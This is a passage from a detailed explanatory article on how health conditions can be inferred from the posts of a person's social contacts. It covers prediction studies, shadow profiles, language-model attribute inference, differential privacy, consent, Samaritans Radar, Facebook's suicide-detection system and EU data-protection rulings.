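3. Make every prediction from posts written before a set date, using only what contacts wrote on their own pages.
4. Find out who is ill after that date without looking at any posts, by testing everyone for influenza or interviewing everyone about depression. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) suggests a cheaper option, which is to check an indirect label against clinical data for some of the participants.
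5. Repeat the predictions with each target's contacts replaced by strangers of similar age who use the same forums, live in the same area and posted in the same weeks.
6. Report precision at the real base rate, and errors by gender, race and number of contacts.

The most important results are those for ill people who have never mentioned their illness online. With 100 such people, researchers could measure a recall of 0.74 to within about nine percentage points. If a tenth of users have depression and half of those never mention it, researchers would need about 2,000 participants to find 100. For a condition that affects 2% of people, they would need 10,000, again assuming that half never mention it.

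The real contacts' posts would add information beyond a person's age, location and interests if they identified these silent patients better than the strangers' posts did. If both sets of posts did equally well, a program could be just as accurate without data on who anyone's friends are.

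## Can a person escape the inference by staying silent or leaving?

Bagrow and colleagues estimated that after someone deletes their Twitter account, the platform could keep about 95% of its potential to predict what that person would write. Most of that 95% doesn't depend on having data from the person's real friends.

### Predicting someone's next word

The study covered 927 Twitter users who tweeted in English and had between 50 and 500 followers, along with the 15 accounts each mentioned most often. The researchers collected about 31 million tweets, excluding retweets.

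Their basic measure was the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about a person's next word given everything before it. It is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely words to choose from. A typical user's tweets had an entropy rate of about 6.6 bits, which is like choosing among 2^6.6, or about 97, words. The average user's vocabulary was about 5,000 words, so people repeat themselves a lot.

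The researchers estimated the entropy rate, h, from these repetitions:

h = N log₂ N / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_N)

N is the number of words in the text. For each word, Λ is the length of the shortest run of words starting there that the person had not written before. Someone who often reuses phrases has longer runs and therefore a lower entropy rate. In a text of 10,000 words, 6.6 bits corresponds to an average run of about two words.

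For cross-entropy, the researchers used the same calculation but searched for each run in a contact's earlier tweets instead of the target's own. With several contacts, they took the longest match from any of them.

They then converted these rates into predictability, the highest share of next words that any program could guess correctly. The target's own past tweets gave an average of about 53%. A single contact's tweets usually gave less, but those of eight or nine contacts together gave about as much. The researchers had data on only 15 contacts per person, so they fitted a curve to estimate how high predictability would go with unlimited contacts.

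| Text used to predict the target's next word | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target's own past tweets | 53% |
| Strangers' tweets (extrapolated) | 51% |
| Contacts' tweets (extrapolated) | 61% |
| Contacts' and target's tweets (extrapolated) | 64% |

The 95% is the ratio of the last two rows, 60.8% to 64.0% before rounding. The strangers' row comes from two controls. In one, the researchers swapped contacts between users at random, and in the other, they replaced each contact's tweets with random tweets posted in the same hour. Both approached 51.2%, which is 80% of the 64.0%. By this measure, a platform could reach 80% of that figure without any data from the target or the target's friends, because people use the same common phrases and discuss the same news. Using the real friends' tweets raises the share from 80% to 95%.

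### What the 95% leaves open

Predictability is an upper limit, and Bagrow and colleagues did not build a program that reaches it. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains that such limits are useful for judging how much existing methods could improve.

The limit also doesn't directly measure how well a program could diagnose an illness. A program could guess every "the" and "of" correctly and still miss the one word in a thousand that suggests depression, or it could predict few of a person's words but find that clue. Contacts could therefore hold more, or much less, than 95% of the available information about an illness.

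Nobody in the study by Bagrow and colleagues left Twitter. The contacts' tweets came from a time when the target was active, and could include replies to the target. The researchers warn that friends may behave differently after someone leaves, and that the information may go out of date.

It may not help much to stop mentioning particular friends, because how often the target mentioned a contact made little difference to how informative that contact was. Contacts who often mentioned the target were more informative than those who rarely did. Contacts with many ties were less informative, which is a reason to doubt that prominent accounts, like those in the Reddit study of suicidal thoughts, are the best ones to infer from.

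### Profiles of people who never joined

A shadow profile is information that a platform holds or could infer about someone who did not supply it. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) tested how accurate such profiles could be, using an archive of Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. The researchers had about 3.4 million public profiles, many of which stated whether the user was interested in dating men, women or both. They combined this with gender to classify sexual orientation.

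The researchers first looked at users who keep this information to themselves. They took about a million users who had stated an interest, hid the answers of some, and trained a random forest on the rest. Its inputs included the orientations, ages and relationship statuses of people up to three steps away in the network.

The researchers scored the program with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The more users disclosed their orientation, the better the program predicted everyone else's. If the share who disclosed rose from 10% to 90%, the fitted trend implies that kappa would rise by about 0.19 for gay men but by less than 0.02 for straight men. Up to 60% of the users the program labeled as lesbian women were labeled correctly, but it identified only 2% to 4% of lesbian women, so staying silent still protected nearly all of them.

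The second test covered people with no account. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could treat later members as outsiders and use only data from earlier ones. They assumed that some members had shared their contact lists, which would show the platform whom the outsiders knew. With 60% of people inside the network and 90% of those sharing their lists, the program correctly classified 52% of outsiders who had at least one friend inside. Guessing "straight man" every time would have done almost as well, because straight men made up nearly half of the people with a stated orientation. But accuracy rose as the network grew, and outsiders with more friends inside were easier to classify.

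In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) studied Friendster again, this time including relationship status. He found that the size of the network and members' willingness to share their contact lists multiply each other's effect. Suppose an outsider has ten friends. If half of them join and half of those share their lists, the platform learns of 2.5 friendships on average. If all ten join and share, it learns of ten, which is four times as many because both proportions have doubled.

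Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, tried to locate people using only friends who had joined Twitter before them and shared their contacts. They counted a friend as sharing contacts if the friend had used Twitter's phone app. They predicted that each person lived in the most common city among these friends. The median error was 69 kilometres, compared with 6,309 for random users, and the predicted city was right 32% of the time. The error was smaller for people with more of these friends.

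No illness was inferred in any of these studies, and location is much easier to infer. The assortativity coefficient for country in the Twitter data was 0.53, compared with 0.087 in the earlier example of an illness twice as common among ill people's contacts. The Twitter researchers also identified people's friends by looking at whom they mentioned after joining, so they had a better record of these friendships than a platform might have for someone who never joined.

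In Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia stresses that his results show only that platforms could build such profiles, not that they do. Facebook did have some of the data such profiles would need. After a bug in 2013, some users noticed that Facebook had phone numbers they had never given it, because their friends had uploaded contact lists.

Staying off a social network doesn't necessarily hide a person's friendships with other non-members. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) took pairs of non-members who appeared in the same member's email contacts and predicted whether the two were connected. Aguiar, Peukert and colleagues describe how Facebook can also use cookies to follow people across any website with a "Like" or "Share" button, even if they never click it.

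### What language models change

The classifiers in the health studies learned from hundreds or thousands of people whose health the researchers already knew or had estimated. A general-purpose language model can make a guess without such examples. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) showed that these models can infer personal attributes from ordinary text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts their prompt. The model receives one person's Reddit comments, reasons about them step by step, and gives its three best guesses about an attribute such as age.

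*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process with four agents. One plans the work, one collects a user's posts, one extracts personal details, and one resolves contradictions. The researchers ran the system on 250 Reddit users who averaged 857 posts and comments. It found about 86 attributes per user, some of them health conditions, and worked more than 120 times as fast as human profilers at less than a fiftieth of the cost.

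When two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes, they agreed with every one the system had inferred with high confidence. However, the Reddit users were anonymous, so the researchers could check only whether the posts supported the inferences, not whether a user really had a condition.

Language models are also good at combining clues. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 users and planted hints about their private lives in 500 posts with images. About 63% of the leaked details required evidence from more than one post. The best program scored 0.55 and the next best 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for specific and sensitive details.

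Other tests gave the models even less to start with. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) supplied only a Twitter username, and the models looked up the account to estimate age, gender, social class and politics. *InferPriv* (2026) tests what private attributes a model can infer about a writer from a single outgoing message.

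All these programs work from what the target has posted or written, so someone who writes nothing gives them little to use. *Decoding the Silent Majority* (2023) comes closer to this situation, using a language model to forecast how people will respond to news headlines. Because many users post very little, it adds information about their most-followed contacts. This improved the forecasts, but the study was not about health. The Reddit study of suicidal thoughts used contacts' posts and a language model, but it trained the model on users whose later posts were known.

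None of the recent studies described here tests whether a general-purpose model can tell if a person is ill from their contacts' posts alone. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) finds that only 5.8% of the published work it examined deals with the wider subject of inferring personal attributes indirectly.

Language models may affect silent people most by interpreting what friends write about them. If someone posts "drove my sister to her psychiatrist again", a word count registers one mention of psychiatry, whereas a language model can work out that the sister is the patient. This inference doesn't depend on homophily. But if friends never mention the person, a language model, like any other classifier, can use only the weak resemblance between friends.

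### Deleting posts and hiding the contact list

Deleting posts removes the target's own words, which are usually the most important evidence. It also removes the comments attached to those posts, which were the main source of information in the Instagram study. A person may not have to delete everything. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that links each inferred attribute to the posts that support it, so people could find and remove the most revealing ones.

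Deleting one's own data does not remove what contacts have written or copies that others have already made. Friendster closed in 2015, but researchers could still study its users because the Internet Archive had saved their public profiles.

A person can hide their contact list to keep outsiders from learning whose posts to read, but their friends' lists may still be public and show the connection. *SocialSpy* (2014) used only publicly available tools to reconstruct friend lists that Facebook users had set to private. Facebook may have closed those routes since, but friends who comment on each other's pages still reveal that they know each other.

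The platform itself always has the friend list. *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us* (2010) notes that removing names from a dataset before releasing it may protect people from those who receive the data, but not from the company that holds the original. A person could also hide their posts from the company by encrypting them, but their contacts would have to do the same, and according to the paper, platforms would probably forbid it if many people tried.

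### Cutting ties and adding false ones

A target can also change who their contacts are. In the earlier example, where 8% of people are ill, a target with four ill contacts out of ten has an estimated 53% chance of being ill. The same method can be used to recalculate that estimate if the target drops or adds contacts.

| What the target does | Ill contacts | Well contacts | Estimated chance of illness |
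|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 53% |
| Drops half of each group | 2 | 3 | 24% |
| Drops two ill contacts | 2 | 6 | 19% |
| Drops all four ill contacts | 0 | 6 | 5% |
| Adds ten well contacts | 4 | 16 | 29% |

Dropping ill contacts works best, but the target has to know which contacts are ill, and those contacts may be the people who best understand what the target is going through. The platform can also keep a record of the old ties, and a former friend's uploaded contact list may still include the target's number.

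Adding healthy contacts takes less effort, but it is easy to counter. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the program counts every contact equally. If it counts only people who follow each other, or gives more weight to contacts who exchange messages often, ten strangers whom the target followed yesterday will have almost no effect. Misleading signals also don't change what the target's real friends write.

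In a working paper on Facebook Likes, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues found that users could block inferences about their personal traits by hiding a small portion of their Likes. But they also showed that a company could make a simple change to its model that kept the inferences accurate and forced users to hide much more. Users can't see which model a company uses, so they can't tell whether they have hidden enough.

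### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees that the result of a calculation will be almost equally likely whether or not the data include a particular record. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about that record. As Beigi and Liu explain, a number called the privacy budget, ε, limits how much the two probabilities can differ. The larger can be at most e^ε times the smaller, which is about 1.1 times when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when it is 1, and 22,000 times when it is 10. A common method is to add random noise to the result, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

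In a social network, a "record" can mean one tie or a whole person with all their ties. Suppose a platform tells an advertiser how many of each user's ten contacts are ill. It has to add enough noise to hide a change of at most 1 in that number to protect one tie, or up to 10 to protect the whole person. The most common kind of noise has an average size equal to the largest possible change divided by ε. In the earlier example, counting ill contacts gave an AUC of 0.72, and the noise would reduce this as follows.

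| What the guarantee protects | ε | Average noise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0.72 |
| One tie | 10 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| One tie | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Whole person | 1 | 10 | 0.52 |

When the protection covers one tie and ε is 1, the advertiser can't be sure whether any particular friend is ill, but can still guess the target's health better than chance. Protecting the whole person reduces the AUC almost to chance, because the answer has to be nearly the same whoever the target's friends are. The answer is then almost useless to the advertiser, so a company that wants to sell such predictions has little reason to offer this protection.

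Protecting whole people reduces accuracy much less for statistics about large groups. Suppose a platform publishes the number of users who have at least one contact with influenza, and nobody has more than 500 contacts. Removing one person changes the total by at most 501, so with an ε of 1 the average noise is about 500. If the true number is a million, that is an error of 0.05%, and a health ministry could still use the figure to follow an epidemic.

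Beigi and Liu point out that the guarantee assumes independent records and weakens when records depend on one another, as friends' records usually do. If three flatmates always fall ill together, the advertiser can look for a change of 3 in the count instead of 1. With an ε of 1, the probabilities can then differ by a factor of e³ (about 20) instead of e (about 2.7).

Differential privacy also doesn't prevent anyone from learning a general pattern and applying it to someone who isn't in the data. If a differentially private study finds that people whose followers complain of coughs often have influenza, a stranger can still read the public posts of a silent student's followers and infer that the student may have influenza. The platform itself still has the exact counts, because the noise is added only to the published answers.

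## Whose consent is needed?

A program can infer from followers' tweets that a student who posts nothing has influenza, possibly without the consent of either the student or the followers. The student has an interest in who learns about the illness, and the followers have an interest in how others use their words, so neither can consent for the other.

Suppose Nadia, who may be depressed, volunteers for a screening study and gives the researchers access to her account. Under one of her posts, her friend Omar has written that he felt the same before he started medication. Nadia can let the researchers estimate her own health, but she can't consent for Omar to their use of what he told her about his. If Omar and all her other friends volunteer and Nadia doesn't, they can share their own posts, but they can't consent to a diagnosis of Nadia.

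Getting everyone's consent is hardly practical. If Nadia has 200 contacts and each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Researchers could instead exclude the ten or so who refuse and use data from the other 190. That would respect the wishes of those ten people, but it would do almost nothing to protect Nadia's privacy, because the remaining data would reveal nearly as much about her.

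### What researchers have done

| Study | Did targets consent? | Did contacts consent? | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Facebook (2018) | Yes | Researchers collected no data from them | Approved |
| Influenza, Twitter (2014) | Not stated | Not stated | Approved |
| Suicidal thoughts, Reddit (2025) | No | No | Researchers considered approval unnecessary |

The Facebook study is the strictest of the three. For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues approached 11,224 patients in a hospital emergency department. About a quarter (2,903) agreed to share their social media data and medical records, and 1,175 of them could log in to Facebook and supply their posts. Raina Merchant, one of the researchers, said in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses* (2018) that "no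 data is collected from their network". A program using only patients' own posts from before the diagnosis predicted depression with an AUC of 0.69, about as good as screening questionnaires when judged against medical records.

Even this approach doesn't keep other people out of the data entirely, because patients' own posts can mention the health of friends and relatives.

For the influenza study, Bodnar and colleagues collected tweets from 913,082 contacts, about 8,800 for each target's account. They warn that similar methods might reveal that a target has HIV from a Twitter name alone, with serious social or economic consequences for that person, but they don't discuss any danger to contacts.

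Shimgekar and colleagues paraphrased the Reddit posts they quoted to make the writers harder to trace. They also recommend that platforms look for early warnings in the posts of a person's trusted or frequent contacts, and be open about doing so. They don't say whether those contacts should be able to refuse.

Their decision not to seek ethics approval for a study of public posts follows a common reading of the American rules for federally funded research, known as the Common Rule. Broadly, it protects living people whom researchers interact with or obtain identifiable private information about. A public post isn't private, so a study that only reads public posts can fall outside the rule. But in a neighbour-based study, the sensitive information is the conclusion the program draws. Nobody has published that Nadia is depressed, even if her friends have published every post the program reads.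 Eichstaedt and colleagues raise this problem, writing that an algorithm may turn social media posts into protected health information. A policy brief on their work from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, calls for clearer guidelines before anyone uses such screening widely.

### Arguments against using contacts' data

*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) classifies the ways one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. Some work through social ties, as when a friend writes that Nadia has started therapy. Others work through similarity, as when a program raises its estimate of Nadia's risk of depression because her friends write about their own. The rest work through difference. If nearly all of Nadia's colleagues share their health data with an employer, her refusal may suggest that she has something to hide.

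These call for different protections. A friend who knows about the therapy can protect Nadia somewhat by keeping quiet. Discretion doesn't help when Omar writes about his own illness, because he has no reason to think he is revealing anything about her. Barocas and Levy think the best defence against inferences from difference is to limit mass data collection, according to Natalie Ram's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

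Genetic data is a surprisingly good comparison for social media data. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, which covers 999 consenting patients, compares social media data to the genome and suggests storing it with patients' consent. But a genome also contains information about relatives. Ram points out that genetics companies ask one person for permission, while police use the resulting profiles to find that person's distant relatives.

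The best objection is that Omar has a right to write about his own depression. If Nadia could veto any post that might reveal something about her, she would limit his freedom to speak, and perhaps deprive him of the support he gets from speaking. Barocas and Levy don't want to make Omar responsible for Nadia's privacy either. They argue that people can barely manage their own privacy choices, so it makes little sense to burden them with everyone else's. Their argument better supports restricting what a company does with Omar's posts than restricting what he can post.

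In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", whether to restrict a use of information depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Omar wrote his comment to comfort Nadia, so an insurer who uses it to estimate her risk of depression breaks those norms, even if anyone could have read the comment. The law lecturer Paul Bernal similarly told The Register (2014) that "We sometimes say 'private' things in 'public' forums".

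A critic could reply that online norms are unsettled and that breaking them is sometimes right. If Omar reads a despairing post by Nadia and phones her sister, he may go against Nadia's expectations, but few people would blame him. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new use of information can be justified if it serves important values better than the old norm did. Whether a health classifier is justified therefore depends partly on whether it helps anyone.

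Economists describe the same problem as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Suppose an app company pays Omar £1 for data that it values at £1.20. He values his lost privacy at 50p, so he accepts. But the data also reveal something about ten of his friends, each of whom loses privacy worth 20p. Omar and the company gain 70p between them and the friends lose £2, so the overall loss is £1.30.

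When people sell their data, they also affect how much their friends appear to value privacy. Once Nadia's friends have sold theirs, the company behind the app can infer much of what it wanted to know about her. She has less left to protect, so she may sell her own data for a few pence, and the company could wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about privacy.

But externalities can also be positive. If Omar's data helped a clinic find one of his friends who needed treatment, or helped a city detect an epidemic, people who considered only their own privacy would share too little. The externality argument therefore leads to different conclusions for an insurer and a clinic, and working out the balance requires putting a value on both the lost privacy and the help.

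### The case for use

Eichstaedt and colleagues cite estimates that only 13% to 49% of Americans with depression receive even minimally adequate treatment. Family doctors often miss the condition, partly because they may have only 15 minutes for everything a patient needs to discuss. A program can check many people at little extra cost, without asking them to fill in a questionnaire.

It might also find people sooner. In a smaller group of 307 patients, the Facebook program could detect a signal about three months before depression first appeared in the medical record. The people who most need to be found may also be the least likely to consent. Someone who hides an illness from friends will probably not volunteer for a study of it. If that person also rarely posts, their contacts may provide the only evidence online.

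However, an earlier prediction is useful only if it leads to earlier help, which the study did not test. The three-month warning was also weak, with an AUC of 0.62. Treatment for depression normally requires the patient's cooperation, so someone will eventually have to ask for consent. Asking before making the inference lets people refuse without being exposed, and avoids having to tell them that a program has already inferred what they were trying to hide.

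Emergencies are the strongest case for acting without consent. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because the danger is clear and waiting could kill them. A neighbour-based classifier rarely provides such clear evidence of danger. At a base rate of 2%, about four in five of the Reddit program's flags would be wrong. Most of the people it flagged would also be conscious and could be asked for consent.

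### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans (2014) launched a Twitter app called Radar. When someone signed up, it began checking the tweets of everyone that person followed for phrases that people in distress often use, such as "I hate myself". If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support. Radar judged people by their own words, unlike a neighbour-based classifier, but it raised the same problem of consent because a follower could put them under observation just by signing up.

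Four days after Radar's launch, about 3,000 people had activated the app, and it was reportedly tracking more than 1.64 million accounts, or about 550 for each person who had activated it, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). Samaritans now acknowledges that it never notified the people whose accounts were tracked or asked for their consent. To opt out, they had to find out that Radar existed and send the charity a message. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* reports that only organisations could opt out at first, and that Samaritans extended the option to individuals after complaints.

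Samaritans replied that the tweets were public, that subscribers could have seen them anyway, and that the app just gave subscribers a second chance to notice a friend in trouble. The charity also argued that people often go online for support when they are struggling, and that avoiding the subject might lead people to hide such conversations.

Critics thought Radar would do that. A tweet sent at three in the morning to a handful of followers is public, but hardly anyone sees it. Radar could put it in the inbox of any subscriber who followed the writer, including a bully or a stalker. Some people with mental health problems said they would have to censor themselves and would lose the support they got from tweeting. This objection is close to Nissenbaum's point, since Radar changed the audience and prominence of a tweet but not its words.

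Basu and Jones (2015), in *Samaritans Radar*, ask whether the app was the victim of a misguided debate about privacy. They note that many people had welcomed it, and that Samaritans believed the "vital interests" at stake would probably justify it legally. Preventing suicides would be a serious argument for the app, but the main evidence Samaritans offered was a 2013 study that found rates of worrying tweets were associated with suicide rates. This doesn't show that emailing a follower helps the person who tweeted.

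Most of the alerts may also have been false. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, noted media reports that only 4% of them were genuine. The Psychologist gives the example of people who write "I want to kill myself" as a joke or an exaggeration. Samaritans had tested Radar on many people, but most of them had some connection with the project, and many were keen for it to succeed. The charity therefore learned little from the test about how people would react to being watched without their knowledge.

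*ICO* (2015), a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, published the regulator's letter to Samaritans about its Radar app. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and had probably broken data protection law. It advised organisations to use public posts only in ways the writers would probably expect and accept, and not to collect the posts if they were unsure and couldn't ask permission. The regulator understood that nobody had complained of actual damage while Radar was running. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

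### Facebook's suicide-prevention system

Facebook's system for detecting suicidal thoughts uses contacts' comments, but only those responding to the target. After testing it in the United States, the company began introducing it elsewhere in late 2017. According to Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), the software scans posts and live videos, and comments such as "Are you ok?" and "Can I help?" can be strong indicators. Trained staff review what it finds and can suggest a helpline to the user or the user's friends, or call the local emergency services.

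The comments also help show how urgent a case is. Facebook (2018) found that friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are" under posts where reviewers thought someone was in imminent danger, and were more likely to write "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones.

Friends' comments can help show whether someone who mentions suicide is at risk. One researcher told Scientific American that people use phrases such as "kill myself" for many different reasons, so it is hard to know from the text alone what someone means. Friends may know whether the writer is joking. Someone who comments "Tell me where you are" probably also wants help to arrive, so using the comment to get help is closer to its purpose than an insurer's use would be.

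But the friend may not expect the help to come from the police. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* reports that in 2018 a Facebook employee in Texas alerted police in India about a 21-year-old who had posted a suicide note. It adds that some suicide-alert technologies appear to have led police to detain people for psychiatric treatment against their will. A friend who knew this might send a private message instead of commenting, and the system would lose the comment as a signal.

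Facebook describes the comments it uses as "aggregated, de-identified". Aggregation and de-identification protect the people who wrote the comments, but they can't protect the target, because the system is designed to find that person.

The company announced the system publicly but did not ask users individually for consent, and in 2017 it said they could not opt out. It left out the European Union, where it would have needed express consent from each of its 250 million users, according to VICE News. *Suicide prevention*, a current page from Facebook's parent company, Meta, still lists comments of concern among the signals and says the technology is used in many countries. In a 2021 update to *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (Davis, 2019), the company stressed that its algorithms look for worrying content and are not meant to diagnose anyone, though this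 distinction may matter little to a user whom the police visit as a result.

The public evidence of benefit consists mostly of counts. Facebook told Fortune (2017) that first responders had checked on people more than 100 times in a month because of the software. Good Morning America later reported that Meta had made more than 19,000 emergency referrals in a year across Facebook and Instagram, though user reports may have prompted some of these. Neither number shows how many people were in danger or how many the visits helped or harmed.

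Relying on friends' comments makes the benefit harder to judge, because a friend who comments has already noticed the problem and might have called for help anyway. The person with most to gain from an automatic warning is someone whose post nobody answers, but such a post has no comments for the system to use. Meta could learn more by comparing later suicide attempts among people who scored just above its cut-off for human review with those among people who scored just below it. The two groups would be at nearly the same risk, so a difference would be good evidence of whether the system helps, and Meta would not have to withhold help from anyone who now receives it.

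## Does the law protect health facts inferred from other people's data?

Suppose a company collects public posts by Nadia's friends, estimates an 80% chance that she is depressed, and sells the score to a life insurer. Nadia has never posted about her health, but her friend Omar, whose posts the company collected, has written publicly about his own depression. In the European Union, the company would very probably need Nadia's explicit consent. In the United States, her protection depends mostly on which state she lives in and what the buyer does with the score.

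### Three European rulings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whoever supplied it. Article 9 bans companies from processing certain kinds of sensitive data, including health data, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The regulation defines health data as personal data "related to the physical or mental health of a natural person" that reveal something about that person's health status.

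A depression score with Nadia's name on it seems to fit this definition. Three rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, make it hard for the company to argue otherwise on the grounds that it only processed other people's ordinary posts or that the score is a guess.

The closest parallel is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. The head of a publicly funded Lithuanian organisation had not filed a declaration of interests. The state ethics commission would have published the declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. A partner's name can reveal the sexual orientation of both people, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

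Part of the dispute was about the wording of Article 9, which covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. This difference might suggest that health data need a more direct link to the person's health. The judges rejected that reading, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". Data are sensitive if someone can work out the sensitive fact "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

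The second ruling, C-252/21, arose because the German competition authority objected to Meta linking people's Facebook accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that Article 9 applies whether the sensitive information concerns a user of the network "or any other natural person". It applies even if the information is incorrect and the company was not trying to obtain it. Nadia would therefore be protected even if she had no account and the score was wrong.

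In *Lindenapotheke* (case C-21/23, 2024), a rival sued a German pharmacist for selling medicines on Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. The medicines needed no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for somebody else. The CJEU held that the orders were health data even if the medicines were intended for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability". It added that an order could also reveal the health of another identifiable person, such as a relative whom the customer mentioned.

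### How much evidence makes a post health data?

None of the three cases involved a statistical score, and the evidence in them was much stronger than a friend's post. A partner's gender is a good guide to someone's sexual orientation, and people who order hay fever tablets often have hay fever. In the earlier example with an 8% base rate, learning that one contact is ill raises the estimate for the target only to 16%.

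If any change in probability were enough to count, Omar's post about his depression would be health data about all his friends. A social network might then need explicit consent from each of them just to store it. Courts are unlikely to read the law that broadly. But if they required near-certainty, a company could avoid Article 9 by making its predictions vague.

It makes more sense for legal protection to start with the score than with the post, because the score is about Nadia's mental health from the outset, while Omar's post relates to her only once the company uses it to assess her. The company could still argue that a weak score reveals nothing, but that argument would be awkward for a business that sells the score as a sign of depression.

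The company might also point out that the posts were public. Article 9 has an exception for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public", but in the Meta case the judges limited it to people's own data, so Omar's posts can't bring Nadia's depression under the exception. For the exception to cover his own depression, Omar must have clearly chosen to make the information available to everyone, for instance through privacy settings that he understood. If he did, the company would still need one of the GDPR's general legal grounds for using his post.

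If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A collection of friends' posts will almost always include something about somebody's health, such as a remark about a cousin's epilepsy.

A suicide-prevention service might instead rely on the need to protect someone's life. Under the Meta ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a social network cannot, in principle, use this ground to justify linking accounts to data from other sites. The ruling concerned routine commercial processing, so it doesn't settle what a platform may do in an emergency. But the corresponding exception for health data applies only when a person is physically or legally unable to consent, and most people flagged by a classifier can consent.

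### What Nadia and Omar could demand in Europe

Under EU law, the same information can be about two people. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU treated an examiner's comments on an exam paper as personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. By the same reasoning, Omar's post is his own data and arguably also becomes Nadia's when the company uses it to assess her.

| Demand | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
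| See what the company holds | Her score, and any available information about its source | His posts, and any estimate of his own health |
| Have data erased | Her score, if the company had no legal basis for it | His posts and any estimate about him, but not Nadia's score |
| Stop the processing | Refuse explicit consent | Object to the use of his posts, if the company relies on its "legitimate interests" |
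| Claim compensation | For damage the scoring caused her | For damage the company caused him |

The right to correct inaccurate data is harder to apply. If Nadia is well, her 80% score may still be correctly calculated. When the program's probabilities are accurate, about one in five people with that score should be well. She could argue that the score gives a false impression of her, and the company could reply that it is an accurate estimate. The three rulings don't settle whether someone can have a probability changed, because they concern only whether Article 9 applies.

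Nadia may have a better argument if the insurer relies on the score. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. If the same reasoning applies to a depression score, Article 22 of the GDPR would bar the decision unless she had explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allowed it.

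Nadia can use these rights only if she finds out about the score. The company is supposed to tell her within a month of obtaining her data, but a company that scores people secretly will probably ignore that duty too. In *Lindenapotheke*, the judges allowed national laws that let a competitor sue over a breach of the GDPR, so under such a law a rival could take the company to court before Nadia found out. Regulators can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

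### Proposed changes to European law

The European Commission considered removing much of this protection. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have limited the extra safeguards to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive fact, as the law firm Gibson Dunn describes in *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. Friends' posts reveal a person's health only indirectly, so the company's collection of them would probably have fallen outside Article 9.

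The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published on 19 November 2025, according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", as Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The published proposal would still have narrowed the definition of personal data, making it depend on whether the organisation holding the data could identify the person. A broker that held Nadia's score under an advertising number instead of her name could have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it. The governments of the member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, opposed this change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text removed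 both this change and the one to the rules on automated decisions.

In October 2026, the Council agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position would also allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards. That might make it easier to build a depression classifier, but it would not permit anyone to sell Nadia's score. The GDPR's existing wording still applies, because final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. On 19 November 2026, a coalition was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

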